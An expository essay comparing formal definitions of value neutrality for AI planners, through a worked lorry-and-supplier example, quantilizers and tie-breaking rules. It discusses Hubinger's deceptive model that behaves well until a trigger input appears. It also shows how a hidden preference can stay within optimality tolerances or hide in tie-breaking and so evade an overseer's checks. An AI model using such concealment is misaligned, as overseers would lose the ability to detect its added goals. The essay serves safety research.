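# Formal definitions of value neutrality for AI planners

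## What a planner is and what it would mean for it to add no preferences

A planner is a procedure that takes an objective and a description of the world and returns a plan for achieving that objective. For example, route-finding software takes a driver's destination and wish to get there quickly, and returns a route. In AI safety research, a planner counts as value-neutral if it serves the objective it receives and adds no preferences of its own. Software that steers drivers past a sponsor's restaurants would not be value-neutral. Software that finds fast routes reliably but scenic ones only by luck might not be either.

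The informal notion of neutrality leaves open whether a planner that is merely bad at some objectives is biased against them, and what a neutral planner should do when two plans serve the objective equally well. There are several natural ways to formalize it, and they give different results even in very small cases.

### Plans, objectives and planners

A plan is a complete course of action, and an outcome is how things turn out once someone carries the plan out. An objective is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When a plan could lead to several outcomes, decision theorists score it by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of those outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

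EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is a plan, the sum runs over the outcomes o, p(o | a) is the probability of o if someone carries out a, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 in any weather. Without it, rain has utility 0 and dry weather has utility 10, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the three outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. An objective therefore has to specify more than a ranking of outcomes, because the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities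 can change which plan is best. The zero point and the unit don't matter, because adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which plan is best.

A planner is a function from objectives to plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines it as a map from reward functions to policies, where a policy is a rule fixing what to do in every situation. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that takes a model of the world as a separate input and returns a probability for each action instead of a single choice. Both refinements are useful here, especially the probabilities, since a planner might choose at random between two equally good plans. F(a | U) denotes the probability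 that planner F picks plan a when the objective is U, with the description of the world held constant.

Both papers try to infer what people want from what they do. In both, the planner is whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, including whatever causes the person's mistakes, so a planner need not plan well. One planner that Shah and colleagues simulated was myopic. On a small grid with scattered rewards, it looked only a few steps ahead, so it headed straight for a nearby reward and missed a larger one further away. This limitation can look like partiality, because the planner does well on any objective whose rewards are nearby and badly on the rest.

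Because a planner is a map, a single plan can't show whether it is neutral. Suppose that a logistics program, told to save time, sends a lorry by the north road to supplier X. The program may be heavily biased towards X or not at all. Finding out requires considering what it would have returned for other objectives, including some that no customer will ever supply. Every definition of neutrality that covers more than whether the planner chose well this time depends on what it would return for those other objectives, or on how it would respond to changes in the problem.

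### Where the question arose

Evan Hubinger raised the question in 2019, in the essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He was concerned about trained models that have become planners themselves. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on some measure of performance, and a model can score well by searching internally over possible strategies. The objective that guides this search may differ from the measure the trainers used, and the difference may show only after deployment. Testing the model on more inputs does not reliably solve this problem, because a deceptive model could behave well until its input contained the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. No tester could construct that input in advance.

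Hubinger concluded that an overseer has to look inside the model. In one of his two sketches of how this might work, he conjectured that the most competitive models will run highly coherent optimisation processes. If so, it should be possible to separate such a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective. Engineers could build the network with a compartment for each, inspect it to confirm that nothing belonging to one compartment has ended up in another, and reward it in training for being easy to inspect. The overseer would then check that the objective is aligned with what people want, but would only need to check that the world model and optimisation procedure are value-neutral.

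Here, the planner is the optimisation procedure together with the world model. This division is attractive because, if the planner is neutral, every value in the system is in the objective, and people only have to argue about values there. But the planner needs its own check because, as Hubinger points out earlier in the essay, a model can have an aligned objective and still search in a way that is not aligned. For instance, a deceptive model that trains or selects further policies could run a search that tends to find policies favourable to itself.

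The essay does not define value neutrality. It suggests testing for it by using impact measures, formulas that safety researchers had devised for a related purpose, to score how far an action favours some values over others. Hubinger later wrote a numerical measure of this kind. Some of his readers doubted that a model's optimisation procedure can be separated from its objective at all. Even if it can, the overseer still needs to know what property to look for.

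### Neutrality in performing a function

The most developed account of the informal notion comes from philosophy and concerns algorithms in general. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown 2023) begins with a tour guide who is supposed to show visitors the local attractions but keeps taking them to shops that pay the guide a kickback. Its second example is the many modern copy machines that refuse to copy banknotes. Neither the guide nor the machines perform their function neutrally, because something foreign to the aim of the activity, such as the guide's income or the integrity of the currency, affects how the activity goes. Phillips-Brown generalises that an algorithmic system is neutral only if no value external to its aim influences how it arrives at its output.

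A system's "aim" here means the task that makes it the kind of system it is. A search engine may exist to make money for its owner, but its task as a search engine is to return relevant pages. Similarly, a copy machine that refuses to copy banknotes is still a copy machine. A planner's task is to serve whichever objective it receives, so the same consideration can be internal to its aim under one objective and external under another. A preference for supplier X is right when the objective is to buy from X, but it is an intrusion when the objective is to save time.

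Phillips-Brown also distinguishes two ways an external value can intrude. It overrides the aim when it makes the system rank a worse result above a better one. The European Union found that Google had done this by ranking its own shopping service above more relevant rivals. An external value supplements the aim when it settles a choice that the aim leaves open. He argues that supplementing is unavoidable in search because relevance has several dimensions, such as how well known a subject is and how much a page tells the reader about it, and some other value has to determine how to weigh them.

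This argument is weaker for a planner. A utility function gives every outcome a single number, so whoever wrote the function has already done the weighing, and any two plans are comparable. The choice remains open only when two or more plans share the highest utility, but such ties are common enough to cause considerable trouble.

"Adds no preferences beyond its given objective" thus demands that the planner serve the objective and that nothing else influence its choice. A planner can meet either demand without meeting the other. A guide who knows two equally fine churches and always picks the one whose gift shop pays him commission serves his visitors well, but the commission influences his choice. A guide who wanders the streets at random has no such influence on his choices, but he does little to serve his visitors. Phillips-Brown's condition captures the second demand. It does little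 to rule out the wandering guide, but it doesn't need to, since Phillips-Brown offers it only as a necessary condition.

None of this makes neutrality good in itself. Most people are glad that copy machines won't copy banknotes, and Phillips-Brown argues that what matters is always which values play a role and what that role is. A perfectly neutral planner would help a poisoner as effectively as a doctor. This is compatible with Hubinger's scheme, which uses a separate check for the poisoner's objective.

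### Four plans and six objectives

An example small enough to work out in full helps to compare definitions. A firm has to fetch a part. Its lorry can take the north road or the south road, and it can buy from supplier X or supplier Y. That makes four plans:

- plan 1: north road, supplier X
- plan 2: north road, supplier Y
- plan 3: south road, supplier X
- plan 4: south road, supplier Y

Each plan leads with certainty to one outcome, so its expected utility is the utility of that outcome. Suppose the firm cares only about time and the north road is quicker. The "time" objective then gives 1 to both north plans and 0 to both south plans. The choice of supplier does not affect this utility, so plans 1 and 2 tie.

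The full set of objectives contains all six ways of giving 1 to two of the plans and 0 to the other two.

| Objective | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north ("time") | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| south | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| plans 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| plans 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four of these objectives depend only on the road or only on the supplier, and the last two depend on the combination. The objective "Plans 1 and 4" would suit a firm that wants to avoid turning the lorry round, if X's loading dock faces the north road and Y's faces the south. Each plan scores 1 under exactly three of the six objectives, so the set favours no plan over another.

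All utilities in the example run from 0 to 1 by stipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that when utilities measure different people's preferences, a 10 for Alice may not be worth the same as a 10 for Bob. Likewise, a 1 for "north" may not be worth the same as a 1 for "X". Any definition that compares gains across objectives depends on the stipulated common scale.

### Seven planners to test

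The *uniform maximiser* picks at random, with equal chances, among the plans that score highest.

The *X-favouring maximiser* also picks only from the highest-scoring plans, but it breaks ties in favour of supplier X. If the tied plans all use the same supplier, it picks among them at random.

The *near-maximiser* takes the best plan that uses supplier X, provided that plan scores within 0.05 of the best plan overall. Otherwise it behaves like the uniform maximiser. (If several X plans are equally good, it picks among them at random.)

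The *fixed planner* always returns plan 1.

The *random planner* ignores the objective and gives each plan a chance of one in four.

The *minimiser* picks at random among the plans that score lowest.

The *uneven planner* acts as the uniform maximiser when the objective depends only on the road or only on the supplier, and as the random planner for any other objective.

The next table gives the plan or plans that each planner may choose. Where it lists more than one, they have equal chances.

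| Planner | north | south | X | Y | plans 1 and 4 | plans 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform maximiser | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| X-favouring maximiser | 1 | 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Near-maximiser | 1 | 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fixed planner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random planner | any | any | any | any | any | any |
| Minimiser | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
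| Uneven planner | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | any | any |

Several of these have precedents in work on other problems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) examines which ways of making decisions tend to lead an agent to keep its options open. Its cases include a maximiser that breaks ties uniformly at random, a chooser that ignores its input and gives every option the same chance, and a "stubborn" chooser that always takes the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner "indifferent" if it maps every reward function to the same policy. They also define the negative of a planner, which treats each reward function as the original planner would treat that function with its signs reversed. The minimiser is the negative of the uniform maximiser, so in the four-plan example it behaves under "north" exactly as the uniform maximiser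 does under "south", and likewise for the other two pairs of opposites.

The near-maximiser and the X-favouring maximiser have identical rows, so no experiment limited to the six objectives could tell them apart. Under those objectives, an X plan either ties for best or falls short by a full point. To distinguish the two planners, we need an objective under which an X plan falls only slightly short. Suppose supplier Y's depot is slightly nearer, so that a finer measure of time scores plan 2 at 1, plan 1 at 0.97 and the south plans at 0. The X-favouring maximiser takes plan 2, while the near-maximiser takes plan 1, giving up 0.03 to buy from X. In Phillips-Brown's terms, the preference for X supplements the objective in the X-favouring maximiser and overrides it, within limits, in the near-maximiser.

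The near-maximiser's choices also depend on the scale of the utilities, unlike a true maximiser's. Dividing all the utilities by 100 would shrink every gap in the example to 0.01 or less, and the near-maximiser would then buy from X even when the objective was to buy from Y. The example therefore has to keep the scale at 0 to 1.

Of the seven planners, only the uniform maximiser seems to meet both demands. The X-favouring maximiser fully serves all six objectives, but it buys from X except when the objective is Y itself, whereas the uniform maximiser buys from each supplier half the time on average across the six. The random planner fails to serve the objective, but it is hard to name anything it prefers. The objective alone determines which plans the minimiser may pick, but those are the plans that serve it worst. The fixed planner might have an overwhelming preference for plan 1 or might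 simply be broken, and the table would look the same either way. The uneven planner favours no road or supplier, though it may favour a kind of objective. Whether that amounts to a preference is one of the main points on which the definitions disagree.

The table also supports the point about single plans. If the objective is "time" and the planner returns plan 1, this rules out the minimiser but leaves the other six possible.

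A useful definition of "nothing else moves its choice" has to constrain how the planner maps objectives to plans. Requiring only that the choice depend on the objective and nothing else would not rule out any of the seven planners, because the world stays constant in the example and only the objective varies. Even the X-favouring maximiser would qualify, because its preference for X is built into the map from objectives to plans rather than supplied as an extra input.

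### The candidate definitions

There are four main candidates, each of which the informal notion makes plausible:

- *Exact optimality*: every plan that the planner may choose has the highest expected utility by the supplied objective.
- *Invariance*: changing a feature that is irrelevant to the objective leaves the planner's choice of plan unchanged.
- *Symmetry across objectives*: permuting the utilities of the plans permutes the planner's choice probabilities in the same way.
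- *Equal benefit*: handing an objective to the planner, compared with doing nothing, raises expected utility by the same amount whichever objective it is.

Turner and Tadepalli define a weaker condition than symmetry. A planner is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, some permutation of its objective makes it favour the second.

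## Choosing only plans that are best by the supplied objective

If a planner never picks a plan when a better one is available, it seems to serve its objective as well as any planner could. Exact optimality turns this idea into a condition. A planner F is exactly optimal if, for every objective U and every plan a,

F(a | U) > 0 only if EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every available plan b.

This definition is a good one to try first. Decision theorists already use maximising expected utility as their standard model of choosing well. The condition does not depend on the zero point or unit of the utilities. It applies to one objective at a time, so nobody has to decide whether a utility of 1 for "north" is worth as much as a utility of 1 for "X". It also excludes any preference that overrides the objective, even slightly, in Phillips-Brown's sense.

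### Scoring the seven planners

Regret is the utility of the best available plan minus the utility of the plan chosen. For a planner that chooses at random, the table shows the average regret over its possible choices.

| Planner | Average regret over the six objectives | Largest regret on any of the six | Exactly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform maximiser | 0 | 0 | yes |
| X-favouring maximiser | 0 | 0 | yes |
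| Near-maximiser | 0 | 0 | no |
| Fixed planner | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| Random planner | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Minimiser | 1 | 1 | no |
| Uneven planner | 0.17 | 0.5 | no |

The near-maximiser has no regret on any of the six objectives, but the definition covers all objectives. It fails because, under the finer measure of time, it gives up 0.03 to buy from X.

The random planner fails even though it has no identifiable preference, while the X-favouring maximiser passes despite its obvious preference for X. Exact optimality requires a planner to choose only from the best plans, but it doesn't restrict how the planner divides probability among plans that tie for best. Each of the six objectives has two best plans, so even among planners that never randomise, 2⁶ = 64 are optimal on all six. Four of these buy from X at every opportunity, and another four buy from Y at every opportunity.

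### When every plan is best

The condition becomes weaker as more plans tie for best. Under a constant objective, every outcome has the same utility, so the condition rules out no plans, and even the minimiser and the fixed planner satisfy it. A constant objective also gives the planner no reason to pick one plan over another, so any consistent pattern in its choices must come from somewhere else. An added preference would be easiest to see in this case, but exact optimality cannot detect it.

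Excluding constant objectives from the definition would not help much. Suppose the firm wants the part by Friday, and all four plans deliver it by then. An objective that gives 1 to delivery by Friday and 0 to anything later is constant over these plans. If we add a fifth plan, leaving the lorry in the yard, it scores 0 and the objective is no longer constant. But the original four still tie, and the definition allows the planner to choose any of them. Objectives that have a pass mark or cover only a few features of the world often produce such ties. The definition needs some supplement to settle how a neutral planner should choose among tied plans.

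### Whose probabilities?

Expected utility depends on probabilities as well as utilities, and a hidden preference can affect either. Suppose a planner wrongly gives plan 2 a 10% chance of failure, and a failed errand is worth 0. Under "time", it scores plan 2 at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and plan 1 at 1. It therefore always buys from X under that objective, and this choice is exactly optimal given its beliefs.

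If the planner undervalues plan 4 in the same way, its choices under all six objectives match those of the X-favouring maximiser. It buys from Y when the objective is Y, because 0.9 is still more than 0, and it buys from X whenever an X plan ties. The undervaluing does more damage under finer objectives, where the planner chooses an X plan over a Y plan whenever the X plan's true utility is more than nine-tenths of the Y plan's. It can therefore lose almost 0.1 of true utility while always choosing the plan it calculates to be best.

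The mistake may come from unrepresentative records, for example if all the planner's data on supplier Y come from one snowy winter. But a preference can also produce the belief. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) models a decision-maker who chooses beliefs along with actions to raise the subjective expected utility of a given alternative, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. If some part of a planner gained from purchases at X, this kind of process could lead the planner to underrate Y.

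Letting each planner use its own beliefs makes the definition empty. Suppose a planner believes that all four plans have the same chances of leading to each outcome. Every plan then has the same expected utility under every objective, so the planner is exactly optimal whatever it does. The fixed planner, the random planner and the uneven planner could all pass this way. The minimiser could pass if it believed that each plan leads to one of the other three plans' outcomes, with equal chances. Plan a would then have an expected utility of (S − U(a)) / 3, where S is the sum of the four utilities. This is highest when U(a) is lowest, so the minimiser's choice would be optimal under its own beliefs.

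So the probabilities have to come from outside the planner. The true probabilities are too demanding a standard. If a rockfall that nobody could have forecast was always going to close the north road, sending the lorry north was a mistake by that standard, but the mistake is not evidence about the planner's preferences. It is better to use the description of the world that the planner receives as an input. In the four-plan example, this description settles every outcome, so the pessimist about Y fails.

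An AI system that learns its own model of the world may receive no such description. Its choices might then have to be judged against the probabilities that its evidence supports, which is a looser standard when evidence is thin. Suppose the firm has used Y ten times without a failure. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a short record, gives a failure chance of (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), about 8%. If X has a record of thousands of successful orders, the same rule puts its failure chance close to zero. A planner that applied the rule would favour X, and I doubt anyone could tell from its choices whether this was caution or prejudice.

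 This is why Hubinger's scheme needs the overseer to check the world model as well as the optimisation procedure.

### The same choices from different beliefs and values

Choices alone are not enough for an overseer to work out a planner's beliefs and check them for bias. For example, a person who pays more for health insurance than the average payout would justify may overestimate the chance of falling ill, or may estimate it correctly and value money more when ill. In the second case the person's utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of a given sum depends on the state of the world. Kenneth Arrow observed in 1974 that state-dependent preferences make it impossible to separate tastes from beliefs uniquely by observing choices.

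Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane analyzed the general case in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Under standard theorems, a person's choices determine a single probability assignment only once we fix which prizes have the same value in every state. In one of their examples, the prizes are in two currencies and the exchange rate is uncertain. If a fixed sum in one currency has the same value in every state, a fixed sum in the other doesn't, and the "unique" probabilities depend on which currency is treated as constant.

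The mathematics is short. The expected utility of plan a is a sum over states s:

Σ p(s) × U(a, s)

If we replace the probabilities p(s) with different ones, q(s), and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s) / q(s), every term in the expected utility sum stays the same, so every choice does too. The only requirement is that p and q assign positive probability to the same states.

For the lorry, suppose that Y's depot is shut on 1 day in 100, and nobody knows in advance which. Plan 2 is worth 1 if the depot is open and 0 if it is shut. Plan 1 is worth 0.95 either way. By the correct probabilities plan 2 is better, at 0.99 against 0.95. Now compare two planners that both choose plan 1:

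| | Chance that Y is shut | Weight on open days | Weight on shut days | Score of plan 1 | Score of plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reweighter | 0.01 | 10/11 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The pessimist overestimates the chance that the depot is shut. The reweighter has the right probability but gives outcomes on shut days ten times as much weight, which the objective doesn't call for. Changing the objective won't distinguish them, because probability times weight is 0.9 for open days and 0.1 for shut days for both planners, whatever the utilities are. If each planner is judged by its own beliefs, the pessimist is exactly optimal and the reweighter is not. Both fail when judged by the supplied probability of 1 in 100, so the overseer doesn't need to know which is which.

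Extra information can sometimes separate the two. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed how to recover a unique probability by also considering how the agent would choose if it supposed particular probabilities. Similarly, we can give a planner various descriptions of the world. If the pessimist accepts a description in which the depot is shut on 1 day in 100, it switches to plan 2, while the reweighter stays with plan 1. The test fails if the pessimist skews every description it receives in the same direction.

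### Nearly the best plan

Few real planners achieve exact optimality on large problems, because there are too many plans to compare. A lorry with 25 stops can visit them in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders. Pursuing small improvements can also delay action. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a fault in robot navigation that it calls optimality compulsion, in which an agent postpones setting off while it keeps replanning for gains typically below 1%. The signs are frequent replanning, a small median improvement from each replan, a high ratio of planning to execution, and a later arrival than an agent that settles for an adequate route. The paper proposes that the agent commit to a plan and switch only for a material gain, a safety problem or new information that changes the costs.

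Relaxing the definition to allow any plan whose expected utility is within some tolerance ε of the best would let the near-maximiser pass whenever ε is at least 0.05. Suppose the utilities of plans 1 to 4 are 0.96, 1, 0 and 0.04. The near-maximiser picks plan 1, with a regret of 0.04. Over 25 such decisions it loses 1 in total, which equals the difference between the best and worst plans in a single decision. All 25 orders go to X, although the objective slightly favoured Y every time.

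Any positive tolerance leaves room for this. Let h be a hidden preference that gives each plan a score between 0 and ε, and let the planner maximise U + h. If it picks plan a over plan b, then

U(a) + h(a) ≥ U(b) + h(b), so U(a) ≥ U(b) + h(b) − h(a) ≥ U(b) − ε.

The planner is always within the tolerance. The argument holds whichever plans h ranks highest, so any second objective can guide the planner once someone scales that objective down to fit the tolerance.

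The second objective can achieve more when more plans are nearly best. If a hidden preference rates those plans more or less at random between 0 and 1, the highest rating among n of them averages n / (n + 1), which is about 0.67 for two plans and 0.91 for ten. Long plans may have far more than ten near-best variants. A plan with 20 minor details, each of which the planner can settle in two ways that differ in score by at most 0.002, has over a million variants within 0.04 of the best. A tolerance limits how much an added preference can lower the objective's score, but not the preference's other effects, such as Y losing all its business in the 25 decisions above.

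Applying the tolerance to the whole series of decisions would stop small losses from accumulating. With a total allowance of 0.05, the near-maximiser could divert only one order at a regret of 0.04. But a planner with a hidden preference would use the allowance wherever that best served the preference.

Which plans a fixed tolerance admits depends on the scale of the utilities, as the near-maximiser's choices do. Defining the tolerance as a percentage of the range from worst to best would remove that dependence, but the tolerance would then depend on how bad the worst plan is. If a fifth plan, driving the lorry into the river, is added with a utility of −99, the range becomes 100 and a tolerance of 5% admits all four original plans, including the one with utility 0.

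A planner with no second objective can still acquire a preference through its shortcuts. For example, a planner might go through a list of plans and stop at the first with a utility of at least 0.95. If the X plans come first, it buys from X under five of the six objectives and from Y only when the objective is Y. Listing the plans alphabetically would be enough to cause this, even if nobody wanted it.

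### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner that stops short of the maximum in a more controlled way. Her 2016 paper calls it a quantilizer. Taylor was concerned about objectives that omit something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash.

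A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which assigns each plan a probability without using the objective. D might record how often people choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked plans that together hold a fraction q of D's probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to D. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that at q = 1 the quantilizer imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best plan that has nonzero probability under D.

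Suppose the firm's human dispatchers choose plans 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. They use both roads equally but buy from X four times out of five. With the same utilities as before (0.96, 1, 0 and 0.04), plan 2 ranks first, followed by plans 1, 4 and 3. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps all of plan 2's probability (0.1) and all of plan 1's (0.4), which total 0.5. Dividing each by 0.5 gives plan 2 a probability of 0.2 and plan 1 a probability of 0.8.

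Suppose also that plan 2 does some harm that the objective leaves out, and that this harm is 10 on the same scale. The next table gives the results for several values of q.

| q | Chance of plan 1 | Chance of plan 2 | Chance of plan 3 | Chance of plan 4 | Regret | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.512 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 2 |
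| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last column illustrates Taylor's cost bound. A quantilizer never picks a plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's chance of picking a. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. In the example the cost reaches the bound in every row, because all the harm comes from the plan that ranks first. *when to use quantilization* explains that Taylor also proved a converse: among planners that keep to a given cap on Q(a) / D(a), the quantilizer obtains the most expected utility.

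The bound depends on what the objective leaves out. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the omitted part can make a plan much worse than it looks but not much better. If omitted losses are limited but omitted gains are not, either plain maximising or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed measure of success. In one, a one-legged hopping robot received reward for leaning forward when the real aim was to stay up and travel. Systems trained to maximise the flawed measures scored well on them but badly on the real aims, and the quantilizers beat these systems in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better at hopping than plain imitation of human play, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than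 imitation on the other two tasks, a car between two hills and a pinball game.

A quantilizer inherits the preferences in its base distribution, which is the main concern for neutrality. With q = 0.5 it buys from X 80% of the time, as the dispatchers did, even though Y is slightly better by the objective. The cap also limits how well the quantilizer can serve an objective. If only plan 1 has any value, the quantilizer chooses it with probability 0.8, but if only plan 2 does, the probability is 0.2. If the objective requires something the dispatchers never do, the probability is zero.

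A quantilizer also needs a rule for handling ties. Under the plain "time" objective, plans 1 and 2 tie and together hold half of the base probability, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 can include only part of that probability. Taylor's and Carey's definitions order tied plans arbitrarily. If plan 1 is ranked first, the quantilizer always chooses it, but if plan 2 is ranked first, each plan has a one-half chance. Turner and Tadepalli use a version that divides the probability between tied plans in proportion to D, which gives X its usual 80%.

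A neutral base distribution would solve the problem, but it is hard to define one. With equal chances for the four plans and q = 0.5, the quantilizer behaves exactly like the uniform maximiser on the six objectives. But what counts as equal chances depends on how somebody divided the possibilities into plans. The usual proposal is to use a distribution that people trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random draw is very likely safe even though nobody has checked each apple. It leaves open where trusted distributions come from. Trust in this sense concerns safety, and a distribution can be safe to draw from without being neutral, for example if it includes only one kind of plan.

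Repetition also weakens the bound on expected harm. If a planner makes 25 separate decisions with q = 0.5, it can make a particular series of choices up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as likely as the base distribution would. The bound is then nearly useless if the harm depends on the whole series. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Recent designs that stop short of the maximum

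A close relative of quantilizing is now common in the training of language models. A comment on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, includes a penalty for moving away from a base model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives the formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The probability of action i is proportional to

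D(i) × exp(η × r(i)),

where D is again the base distribution, r(i) is the reward, and η determines how much reward counts against staying close to the base.

The paper's example has a best action with reward 1 and base probability 1/6, a near-best action with base probability 1/3, and many worthless actions that share the remaining half. If the near-best reward is 0.97 and η = 10, the worthless actions have almost no probability, but the policy still picks the near-best action about 1.5 times as often as the best one, because the base distribution favoured it two to one. The best action becomes more likely than the near-best one only when η exceeds about 23. If the two rewards are exactly equal, their exponential factors are equal too, so the two actions keep their base ratio at every value of η.

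Safety researchers disagree about whether deliberately weaker planning is worth the lost performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that exploiting a flaw in the reward should take more optimisation than doing the intended task, but argues that restricting planning across the board would greatly reduce performance and probably not be worthwhile. It is more favourable to shortening the planning horizon, and cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which short-sighted training combined with approval feedback avoided multi-step exploitation of the reward. A planner with a short horizon would still favour objectives it can achieve quickly, as did the myopic planner that Shah and colleagues simulated.

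*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) replaces maximisation with aspirations, which are targets for the expected result. Suppose the lorry planner has to achieve an expected utility of exactly 0.5 under "time". It can use any mixture of plans that takes the north road with probability 0.5, whereas an exact maximiser could only vary the split between plans 1 and 2. The planner needs some way to choose among the extra mixtures, and designers can give it a safety criterion, such as avoiding extreme actions. That criterion adds a preference the objective did not contain, but the designers chose it and wrote it down, which nobody did with the dispatchers' habit of buying from X.

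## Ignoring features the objective does not mention

The X-favouring maximiser is exactly optimal, yet it gives supplier X most of the firm's business. One way to detect this is to change which plans use X and check whether the planner switches plans to keep using X. Suppose the objective is "time" and the two suppliers are swapped in every plan. Plan 1 now uses the north road and supplier Y, plan 2 north and X, plan 3 south and Y, and plan 4 south and X. Each plan takes as long as before, so plans 1 and 2 still score 1 and plans 3 and 4 still score 0. A planner that serves only the objective therefore has no reason to change its choice.

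Invariance turns this into a condition. Let F(a | U, W) be the probability that planner F picks the plan numbered a when the objective is U and the description of the world is W, and let W′ be the same description with one feature changed. F is invariant to the feature if, whenever the feature is irrelevant to U,

F(a | U, W) = F(a | U, W′) for every plan number a.

The next table applies the supplier swap to the seven planners.

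| Planner | Plans it may choose before the swap | Plans it may choose after the swap | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform maximiser | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | yes |
| X-favouring maximiser | 1 | 2 | no |
| Near-maximiser | 1 | 2 | no |
| Fixed planner | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Random planner | any | any | yes |
| Minimiser | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | yes |
| Uneven planner | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | yes |

Both planners that favour X fail, as they should, because they stay with the supplier and so their plan number changes. The other five pass, but only the uniform maximiser among them is exactly optimal, and the minimiser reliably picks the slowest plans. Invariance only limits what may influence a choice, so even a planner that responds to nothing satisfies it.

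The fixed planner passes because it is defined to return plan 1, whatever that plan contains. A planner that always took the north road to supplier X would have had the same row in the earlier tables, but after the swap it would return plan 2 and fail. The swap can therefore distinguish a planner that always returns plan 1 from one that favours X, which the six objectives alone could not do.

### Two senses of "irrelevant"

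A feature is irrelevant in a weak sense if the objective does not mention it, meaning that outcomes that differ only in that feature have the same utility. The supplier is irrelevant to "time" in this sense, whatever the suppliers are like.

But a supplier can affect punctuality. Suppose X is always punctual, Y delivers the part late on one order in ten, and a late part is worth 0. Before the swap, plan 1 scores 1 and plan 2 scores 0.9. After the swap, plan 1 scores 0.9 and plan 2 scores 1. A planner that pursues only "time" switches from plan 1 to plan 2 because plan 2 now scores higher, and so fails the test. No exactly optimal planner could pass, because exact optimality requires it to pick plan 1 with probability 1 before the swap and 0 after it, whereas weak invariance requires the two probabilities to be equal.

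An organisation may still want a planner to ignore features the objective does not mention. Some buyers hide bidders' names from the people who score the bids, even though a name can be informative. These buyers are adding a value to the objective and accepting some lateness in exchange.

A feature is irrelevant in a strong sense if changing it leaves every plan's probability distribution over utility unchanged. The suppliers in the original four-plan example meet this standard, so a maximiser now passes as long as it breaks ties without using the suppliers. Applied to every feature at once, strong invariance means that, for a given objective, the planner's choice may depend only on the plans' numbers and their utility distributions.

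The strong sense seldom applies. Suppose loading takes two seconds less at X's depot because the gate is wider. If the objective measures time finely enough, the swap changes some plan's utility, so the supplier becomes relevant and the condition no longer restricts the planner. If most things affect most other things a little, hardly any feature is irrelevant, and nearly every planner counts as invariant because there are almost no features to test it on.

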